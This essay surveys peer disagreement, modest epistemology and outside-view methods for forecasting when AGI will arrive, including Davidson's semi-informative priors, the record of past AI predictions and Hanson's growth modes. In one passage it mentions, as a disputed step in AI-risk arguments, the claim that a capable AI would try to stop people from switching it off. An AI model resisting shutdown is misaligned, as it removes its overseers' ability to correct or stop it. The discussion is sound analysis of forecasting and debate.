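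Before they compared answers, Ana could be 95 percent sure of hers. If their mistakes are independent, there was a 4.75 percent chance that she would be right and Ben wrong, the same chance of the reverse, and at most a 0.25 percent chance that they would both be wrong in different ways. Their answers differ, so one of these has happened, and her confidence should fall to about 49 percent.

The philosopher David Christensen discussed a similar bill in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). He later called the rule behind this result the *independence principle*. Under this rule, Ana shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind her own answer when judging how far to trust Ben's. She can consider his record or how much wine he has had, but she can't conclude that he made a mistake just because his answer differs from her $43.20, since Ben could make the same argument about her.

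Adam Elga, another philosopher, defended a similar rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He thought Ana should ask how likely it was, before she did the sum, that she would be the one who was right if she and Ben disagreed. If she could favour her own answer whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude that she was much better at arithmetic than Ben without having checked a single answer, which is absurd.

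Thomas Kelly, a critic of such rules, objects that if Ana did the sum correctly, her working is good evidence that the answer is $43.20, and she shouldn't have to disregard it. This is true, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she can't tell whether she is the one who did the sum correctly, and Ben feels just as sure about his working.

Suppose Ben shows Ana his working, and she sees that he added 25 percent. This is new evidence, so she can use it without breaking Christensen's rule. If she spots a mistake in 90 percent of wrong workings, and sees one that isn't there in 5 percent of correct workings, her confidence should rise to about 90 percent. It should rise further if Ben looks again and agrees. But if she sees mistakes that aren't there in 60 percent of correct workings, her confidence should rise only to 58 percent.

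In arguments about AI, people often get stuck before the point where Ben agrees. One person thinks a step is plainly wrong, such as the claim that a capable AI would try to stop people from switching it off, and the other thinks the first has misunderstood it. They now disagree about the step as they did about the conclusion, and neither has a record of spotting errors in arguments like this one.

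Elga thought his rule required much less in disputes of this kind. His example was abortion. People who disagree about it usually disagree about many related questions too, so they would not have considered each other peers in the first place. The same is often true of people who disagree about AI. But this reasoning makes it easy to dismiss opponents, because a group whose members agree about everything can rate all outsiders as unreliable.

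Hearing the other person's reasons is usually better than learning only their conclusion. Hal Finney, an early contributor to these discussions, gave an example. Two coins land out of sight. One person learns that the first coin is heads, and another learns that the second is. Each reports a 50 percent chance that both are heads. Averaging their answers gives 50 percent, but both people should now be certain that both coins are heads. Each can work out that the other learned of a head, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have reported zero.

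### The dispute over modest epistemology

*Modest epistemology* is the position that people should rarely trust their own reasoning above the consensus of similarly or better informed people. Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) argues for a strong version, in which people should almost always give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one equally reliable person. On his view, when the experts on a question agree, people should believe them, and when the experts disagree, people should have little confidence in any answer.

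Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is, and Beatrice thinks 40 percent. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say the same. If Adam moves the figure back towards his own view because he finds the shape of the leaves persuasive, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80 percent already reflects them. If Beatrice knows that Adam's estimates run 40 points too high, she can correct for it, and they agree at 40 percent. If nobody knows this, ignoring him would make her more accurate, but only by luck.

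The advantage grows with the number of peers. If their errors are independent, the average of ten people's guesses has about a third of the typical individual error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Experts usually deserve even more weight. Lewis gives the example of someone who takes an introductory economics course and learns a seemingly decisive argument that a minimum wage costs jobs. He cites a poll of 38 economic experts who were about evenly divided on the question. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know other things the student doesn't.

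Yudkowsky attacked this way of thinking in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book he published the same year. In the chapter *Inadequacy and modesty*, he coined the term "modest epistemology" while discussing his belief that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at great cost to the country. Someone who follows modest epistemology would look for reasons the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its government debt. Yudkowsky pointed out that the bank's governors would not gain personally from getting the policy right. When the bank changed course and the economy improved, he felt vindicated.

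His other main example is his wife's winter depression, which the usual light boxes hadn't relieved. He could find no study that had tried much brighter light, so he filled their home with lamps, and he reports that it worked. He thinks experts leave such gaps when nobody can profit from filling them. By contrast, anyone who spots a mistake in a stock price can make money by correcting it. An amateur should therefore distrust their own opinion of a stock price much more than their opinion of a central bank.

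*Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, notes that the book starts from its own base rate, the share of high-status institutions with harmful incentives. So Yudkowsky and Lewis both consider evidence about groups of people, and they disagree mainly about the following questions.

| Question | Lewis | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Do bad incentives let outsiders do better than experts? | Seldom. Even a drug company finds it easier to get good results with a drug that works. | Often enough that people should look at the incentives in each case. |
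| Can people tell which disagreements with experts they will win? | Mostly not. Even admired contrarians are wrong more often than they are right. | Yes, if they make many predictions and learn from the results. |
| How much should a person's own reasoning count? | As much as one peer's. | As much as its quality deserves. Other people's bad reasoning is no reason to distrust good reasoning. |

Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky offers much evidence on the second question, which matters most. Lewis's view of contrarians is an impression, and Yudkowsky chose his two successes as examples. To settle the question, someone would have to write down every disagreement with the experts before learning who was right. The Bank of Japan is also a poor example of a layman beating the experts, because some economists were already calling for looser money. One of the best known, Scott Sumner, is modest about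 his own work. In a passage Lewis quotes, he says that economists should reach their own conclusions, but that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

*Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a LessWrong post, agrees with Yudkowsky that general rules about how far to trust experts do more harm than good, but its author had never encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis comes close to it. He admits that his position seems to count against itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, so a modest person should reject it too. Daoust, a philosopher, reports that many of his colleagues think people must regard their own standards as among the most reliable available, since anyone who thinks other standards are better ought to switch to them. Lewis's solution is to be modest about everything except modesty, which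 he concedes is inelegant.

A more practical difficulty is deciding who the experts are. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether a far more powerful explosive was coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, that person would have had to know that the question was about physics. Lewis grants that making this judgment starts to look like taking an inside view, although he thinks it may still take less effort than studying the physics.

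The experts one might defer to on AI include machine-learning researchers, economists, forecasters and people who study AI risk full time, and they disagree. Under Lewis's rule, their disagreement warrants little confidence in any answer, so strong modesty does not justify being sure that AI is safe.

### The charge of ending the conversation

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accuses people of using the phrase to tell others that the discussion is over and that anyone who continues is at fault. He allows that stopping is sometimes right, such as when repeated experiments have settled the question or when someone keeps defending an unlikely idea without offering evidence. A person may also run out of time, but then they should say so and not suggest that nothing is left to discuss.

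A 2008 post in which Hanson extrapolated from the growth rates of past economies particularly annoyed Yudkowsky. Hanson had warned readers to expect excuses for why the next change would be an exception. He added that people keep taking the inside view even after learning that the outside view works better, partly because the inside view lets them show off what they know. Yudkowsky thought this made any further argument look like vanity, so that anyone who explained how a self-improving AI would work would seem to confirm Hanson's diagnosis.

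Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had continued long after the 2008 post. Some kinds of argument tend to be weak, he wrote, "but pointing that out is not the same as trying to end a conversation." He did not mind people exploring the inside view, but objected when they relied on it too much. Another commenter defended him, saying that predicting a certain kind of evidence will be poor is different from trying to stop a discussion. In the commenter's view, Hanson was helpfully telling Yudkowsky which arguments might change Hanson's mind.

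Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions, but he thought this made little difference. He argued that if people lose prestige for relying on an argument, they can discuss it but can't take it seriously, while everyone remains free to rely on the outside view. The commenter replied that calling anyone's evidence weak implicitly threatens their standing in the same way.

The record supports Hanson's account of his own conduct, since he and Yudkowsky had debated the subject at length in 2008. Yudkowsky's complaint fits the remark about showing off better than it fits the forecast. People can test a forecast that an argument will be weak by hearing the argument, but an accusation of vanity is much harder to answer because every further argument looks like more vanity.

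Karnofsky describes how a discussion can continue after someone admits that they can't fault an argument but still gives it little weight. The other person can ask how uncertain the argument is and try to reduce that uncertainty. They can also find better support for a number that both sides had accepted as a guess, or show that a very different kind of argument reaches the same conclusion. Karnofsky says he took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously when he learned that people he respected agreed with it and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox, though neither fact answered a specific objection. The discussion ends, however, if the listener can't name anything that would change their estimate.

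### Who studies the mechanisms

Some people who work on AI risk complain more broadly that too many of their colleagues form opinions from precedent and from one another, and too few work out for themselves how an advanced AI might behave. Relying on the consensus adds nothing to what the field knows, though it feels safe because nobody blames a person for sharing a common mistake. And if nine people repeat what a tenth told them, all ten can look like independent sources.

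Lewis accepts much of this. If everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or notice when the experts were wrong. He also shows how deference distorts the consensus. Suppose Adam gives a claim 80 percent, while Beatrice and a third person, Charlie, would each give it 40 percent on their own. The average is 53 percent. But if Beatrice reports 60 percent out of respect for Adam's view, the average rises to 60 percent, because Adam's opinion now has one and a half times its original weight.

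A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation of a similar problem. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each combines their own impression with the average of the guesses so far. The more they defer to that average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. Without deference, the tenth person moves the average a tenth of the way towards their own impression. If everyone gives 90 percent of the weight to the crowd, the tenth person moves it only a hundredth of the way, so the first few guesses dominate the average for a long time.

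Lewis's remedy is to keep two estimates. Adam can say that the tree is 80 percent likely to be an oak "by my lights" and 60 percent likely all things considered. He should usually report the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and act on the second. He can also spend years developing a theory he thinks is probably wrong, because the field benefits if many people do this and one of them succeeds. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, readers call the two estimates "impressions" and "beliefs", and one reader traces the distinction to a 2008 post by Finney.

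This solves the reporting problem, but perhaps not the motivation problem. Lewis wonders whether most people could spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, and suspects that many great discoveries came from overconfident people. In Karnofsky's experience, people who rely on outside views often have reasonable opinions about subjects they barely know, but improve less with study than people who try to build a complete model and begin by asking naive questions.

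Nobody in this dispute has counted how many people understand the mechanisms or shown that the outside view made such people scarce. Deference to a few admired people could also be a cause, and Lewis sees it in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He thinks they encourage people to trust their own judgement over that of outside experts, yet come close to obeying their own leaders.

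### Weight, attention and respect

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish between giving an argument little weight, declining to examine it, and treating whoever offers it as unserious.

The case for the outside view supports giving some arguments little weight. The planning experiments showed that a detailed story can make a forecast worse, Alexander's reading showed how convincing a false theory can be, and Karnofsky's charity examples show how one guess can dominate a calculation. The weight an argument deserves depends on how often arguments of the same kind have misled the listener. An engineer's calculation about a bridge deserves much more weight than a chain of ten guesses about the next century.

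Deciding whether to examine an argument is different from deciding whether to believe it, because it also depends on how much effort the examination would take and how much harm a mistake would do. A doctor who thinks a lump has a 3 percent chance of being cancer still orders a biopsy. Someone who thinks an argument about human extinction has a 3 percent chance of being right has a similar reason to examine it, or to want someone competent to do so. Nobody can read everything, and people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field gain little by trying, but they are then relying on others to look. Alexander points out that doctors can sensibly ignore the latest exciting study because medicine has institutions that review the studies and report the findings.

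Lewis passes on a suggestion from the researcher Pablo Stafforini for cases where no such institution exists. A sceptic and the person with the unusual idea choose an expert, pay the expert to read the case for the idea, and bet the fee on whether the expert's opinion moves substantially towards it. The sceptic doesn't have to examine the argument, but loses money if it shifts the expert's opinion enough.

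The outside view gives no reason to treat someone who makes a prediction as unserious. A base rate measures how often predictions of a certain kind come true, and careful people make many that fail. Someone's own record can be a reason to distrust them, but a critic who relies on that record should be able to produce it. Dismissal may also fail to achieve its purpose. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog run mainly by law professors, recalls that legal academics once tried hard to treat originalism, the view that judges should follow a constitution's original meaning, as beneath discussion. In the writer's account, this ruined some academic careers and stifled debate in universities, but did not affect how the idea fared in public life.

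## Estimating when advanced AI will arrive from past frequencies

Someone who gives little weight to the technical arguments about AI still needs some probability that AGI will arrive by a given year. AGI has never arrived, so its past frequency is zero, which is plainly too low an estimate for something that many well-funded organisations are trying to build. Forecasters have instead tried to estimate the probability from the number of years of unsuccessful research and from how earlier predictions about AI turned out.

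### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Dividing sunrises by days gives a 100 percent chance that it will rise tomorrow, which is far too confident if *N* is three. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 80 percent after three sunrises. This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing sunrises by days.

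The rule also works for something that has never happened. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first applied it to AGI in this simple form. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 20 percent.

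Davidson did not believe this figure. In 1956, the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It falls to 83 percent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if each lasts a month.

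By 2020 the length of a trial hardly mattered, because 64 years of failure outweighed the two imaginary observations. Monthly trials still give a probability of about 20 percent by 2036. The starting date, however, largely determines the answer, because Laplace's rule does little more than compare the length of the period ahead with the time already spent. Counting from 1800, during the Industrial Revolution, gives 7 percent, while counting from 2000 gives 43 percent.

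### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wanted a prior that used some common knowledge about research but no opinion about how close researchers had come to AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and whether AGI existed yet.

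He kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced the initial 50 percent with a *first-trial probability*, *p*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. After *n* failures:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice of *p* was 1/300 for a trial lasting one year. After 64 failures through 2020, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/(64 + 300), or 1/364. The chance of failure in every year from 2021 through 2036 was 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI in that period was 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent.

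In Davidson's model, 64 years without AGI lowered the estimated yearly chance of developing it only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who initially thought AGI would probably take centuries should not be surprised that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson concluded that this was only weak evidence against AGI arriving by 2036. In his model, a probability much below 5 percent has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

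A low first-trial probability also makes the starting date less important. The table gives the chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 for three starting dates, including around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
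|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 43% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting from then gives a probability of about 0.2 percent, whatever first-trial probability is used, but it weights a Bronze Age year the same as a twentieth-century one. When Davidson gave less weight to years with less technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as only 140 modern years.

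The formula also assumes how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson's general version divides *n* by another number, which he usually set at 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, a setting of 1 lowers the yearly chance to 1/200, a setting of 10 lowers it to 1/110, and a setting of 0.1 lowers it to 1/1,100. He chose 1 because the size of the change seemed reasonable to him. Like deciding how many earlier cases a broad reference class is worth, this is a judgment, and one history of failure can't show which setting is right.

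### Where the 1/300 came from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | More than 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, from which he expected less than one success every twenty years | Less than 1/100 |
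| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Less than 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

The best data came from the conjectures, which Davidson considered the least informative class because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. He thought the first class was the most relevant, but all eleven of its examples were successes, so they can't show how often such efforts fail. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/76. Davidson's cautious estimate of 1/300 allowed for the missing failures and for the possibility that AGI is unusually hard, but he had no count of failures to base that allowance on.

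He called all four arguments fairly weak and said he had picked these classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, implies a 1.5 to 8.9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The second class was partly a check on the method. Anyone can apply the formula to other technologies, and a first-trial probability is too high if it implies that several world-changing inventions should appear every decade.

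### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total AI research to date as one trial. He assumed that a 1/300 chance a year was right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. By comparison, the number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 percent a year.

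At that rate, each year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The sixteen years to 2036 therefore count as 40 ordinary years, and the 64 years of failure count as 159. The chance of success is the number of trials still to come divided by the sum of that number, the number of failed trials, and 299. With trials defined by calendar years, this is 16/(16 + 64 + 299), the same 4 percent as before. Defining them by researchers raises it to 40/(40 + 159 + 299), or 8 percent.

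Davidson also counted each 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To link this to the earlier figures, he had to estimate how much growth in computation was equivalent to a doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, roughly the time it took total AI research to double. That is about five and a half halvings, so Davidson treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research.

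He then had to guess how fast computation would grow. In 2020 the largest training run, OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. If the largest run in 2036 cost $100 million and computation became a hundred times cheaper, the chance of AGI by then was 7 percent, rising to 13 percent if the run cost $100 billion. Davidson combined these results with versions based on the computation performed by human brains and by evolution. Some of those versions counted failures only from the time computers became powerful enough to match a brain, which excluded most of the past failures and raised his central estimate to 15 percent.

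The cautious spending assumption implied that the largest systems would use about 2,200 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that their computation has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a 2,200-fold increase would take about four to six years rather than sixteen.

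Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 were as follows. The last column combines a high first-trial probability with counting from 2000.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

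For his overall estimate, he initially gave each kind of trial a weight of 30 percent and the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

### Progress that does not count

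If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the yearly version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 will give a chance for 2027 to 2036 of 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6 percent. Most of the drop from 4 percent is due to having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance of AGI within ten years was 2.68 percent at the start of 2021 and would be 2.64 percent at the start of 2027.

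AI has improved greatly in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge in 2020, while several models scored over 86 percent by 2024, close to the level of human experts. The calculation doesn't take this progress into account. Its only new input each year is that AGI has not arrived, so it would have given the same 2.6 percent if every AI laboratory had closed in 2021.

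Counting trials by computation doesn't solve the problem. Expected growth in computation raises the forecast probability of AGI because it adds future trials, but if that growth happens without producing AGI, those trials become failures. If a company trained a system with a thousand times more computation than any before it and got most of the way to AGI, this would add about 700 failures to the record.

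Davidson himself listed ignoring the state of the technology as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Someone who thinks today's systems are much closer would conclude that it makes the probabilities too low.

He replied that the result is a prior, to be updated on everything the person in isolation never heard about. The 2.6 percent corresponds to odds of 10 to 369. If the progress since 2020 is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the probability rises to about 12 percent. To reach 50 percent, the progress would have to be 37 times as likely. The prior shows how strong the other evidence needs to be to reach a given probability, but judging how strong that evidence is requires a view about how current systems work and what they still lack. Someone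 who has already counted the growth in computation as extra trials should not count it again as progress.

Some experts who have seen the progress give much earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. The definitions differ, but that date is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent chance by 2100 unless the experts think they have learned a great deal since the prior was set. A sceptic who quotes Davidson's 8 percent as the outside view's answer leaves out the step of updating the prior on later evidence.

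Another objection is that the model treats research as a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report on LessWrong, called the approach "useless", partly because a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a sensible probability. But nobody has to judge the first year in isolation, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25 percent chance of success within a century. Davidson mostly chose his figures by considering periods of that length. The objection still applies to the 25 percent, which was a judgment about difficulty that the reference classes only loosely support.

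Davidson also tested whether the assumption of a constant chance mattered by modeling AGI as requiring several separate achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. With the chance of success in the first century still at 25 percent, requiring two achievements raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent. The estimates remained similar because the models assumed only that at least one achievement was missing in 2020. Evidence that fifty were missing would make the probability far lower, but Davidson had deliberately left out evidence of that kind.

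### The record of AI predictions

Sceptics often appeal to a different record, the many failed predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single date, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

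The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so many must be wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, the most common answer. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death.

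Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or some other argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the count using each predictor's occupation.

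| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Some of these groups are small, but the differences between them are large. The research group AI Impacts, which published Grace's correction, also found in *Group Differences in AI Predictions* that people working on AGI tended to expect it decades sooner than other AI researchers did. The data can't show whether this is because they know more or because optimists are drawn to the field.

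Early AI forecasters may not have been as consistently optimistic as they seem. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but a larger survey from that period was not. The optimists may have been the people most willing to make public predictions. The same analysis found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about the same number of years away, on average. This is some reason to suspect that forecasters responded too little to what happened in between, though most of the predictions were recent, so they provide little evidence about long-run trends.

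### What failed predictions show about the date

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala thought they looked much like the ones that had not yet been tested. All fifteen failed because human-level AI did not yet exist. Davidson's formula already counts the years without human-level AI as failures, so adding a base rate of zero successes in fifteen predictions would wrongly count the same fact twice.

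Until an invention arrives, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed is wrong, whether the invention is one year away or three hundred. The record is also one-sided, because people can tell that a prediction was too early once its date passes, but can't tell that one was too late until the invention exists. To estimate how often such predictions succeed, a forecaster needs predictions about many technologies, including some that have since arrived. Hanson proposed collecting something close to this in 2005.

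Failed predictions of AI are better evidence about the methods behind them than about when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people predicting AI get neither repeated practice nor quick feedback. Many assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain's power, but did not show that this would be enough without new ideas. The failure of those predictions is a good reason to put less trust in current forecasts that make the same assumption, but it matters much less for forecasts that use a different method.

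Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much more uncertain about any date for AI. This means giving more probability to surprisingly early dates as well as late ones, so trusting a forecast less doesn't mean moving it later. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that widely scattered predictions show that many individuals are wrong, but that the predictions may still be informative when taken together.

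Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous claims about AI, including the plans made at Dartmouth. Armstrong reports in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment. So part of their advice to someone worried about bad AI predictions was to build better models, although people often treat the record of failed predictions as a reason not to.

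### A 2026 verdict on outside-view models

Sarma and colleagues discuss the old habit of predicting that AI is about two decades away. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Because 2047 was still only 24 years away, Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the researchers had learned something or were repeating the habit. But the 2022 date was 38 years away, so the respondents had not been following the pattern before. On the prediction platform Metaculus, forecasts for a relatively undemanding definition of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If the forecasters had said "in fifty years" each time, their date would have moved later, to about 2076. The new dates may still be wrong, but a habit of always predicting the same number of years ahead can't explain them.

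Sarma and colleagues say that Davidson's model generally gives later dates than models built from technical details, and that it is mainly useful as a "systematic outside-view check". Models of computation and AI progress may all share the same mistake, so their agreement can be misleading. A forecast based on the history of other technologies is less likely to make that mistake.

The review's summary of the numbers is less reliable. It puts the model's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of this century. Davidson gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and 35 percent with his most aggressive inputs, so his median date was after 2100 in every case. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised, but the summary could still mislead readers about how unlikely Davidson's model made AGI this century.

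How well the check works also depends on the version of the model. The version that counts calendar years doesn't use forecasts of computing power, while the one that counts computation does, and gives higher probabilities. Davidson took its projections of prices and spending from a draft by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose own model is one of the best-known forecasts based on technical details. If those projections were wrong, both models would be wrong.

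## Continuing a trend or modelling its causes

A forecaster can extend a measured series, such as the size of the world economy or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of counting years of failure as Davidson did. This method takes account of how fast things are changing, but a trend continues only while its causes keep operating in much the same way. In three disputes about AI, one side has extended a trend and the other has asked what causes it.

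### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry began with fitting curves. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used a series of 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so the economic historian Brad De Long could estimate production from population.

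Hanson described it as a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode, the economy doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The table gives the doubling times from his preferred version of the model and the ratios calculated from them.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings it produced |
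|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, which matches his figures apart from rounding. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He estimated the date in a similar way. If industry produced only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode was already overdue by 1996, and if it produced as many as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in about 2072.

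The weak point is the 6.3-year doubling time, because the world economy's fastest doubling took about 15 years. Hanson got the shorter figure because his model treats the shift from farming to industry as unfinished. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he explains that he thought the economy was slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years. The 1998 model put the middle of that shift in 2020, so growth should have been speeding up noticeably by now, but it has slowed. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the same history, lists a 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, a 20-year doubling that ended in 1995, and a longer one after that. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the current doubling time at around 25 years.

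The next table repeats Hanson's calculation with each of these doubling times for industry and leaves his earlier modes unchanged.

| Doubling time for industry | Next doubling if the speed-up matches brains to hunting | Hunting to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (Hanson's fit) | 2.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (fastest observed) | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 weeks |
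| 25 years (recent) | 9 weeks | 5 weeks | 36 weeks |

With observed growth rates, Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks becomes three weeks to eight months. His 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article for engineers, "Economics Of The Singularity", contains the same slip between the two figures. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years and multiplies the growth rate by 60 to 250, which gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. But it concludes that the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month", which requires a starting doubling time of six years, a figure the article never mentions.

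The correction matters less than the choice of curve, because even the slowest of these results would be astonishing. Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds up four steadily growing terms. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent rather than 1.7 percent. But it splits industry into an early mode that doubled every 58 years and a later one that doubled every 15, which adds two small speed-ups. The next doubling time could then be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson announced his results in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which gave a range of one month to four years. In December 2000, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

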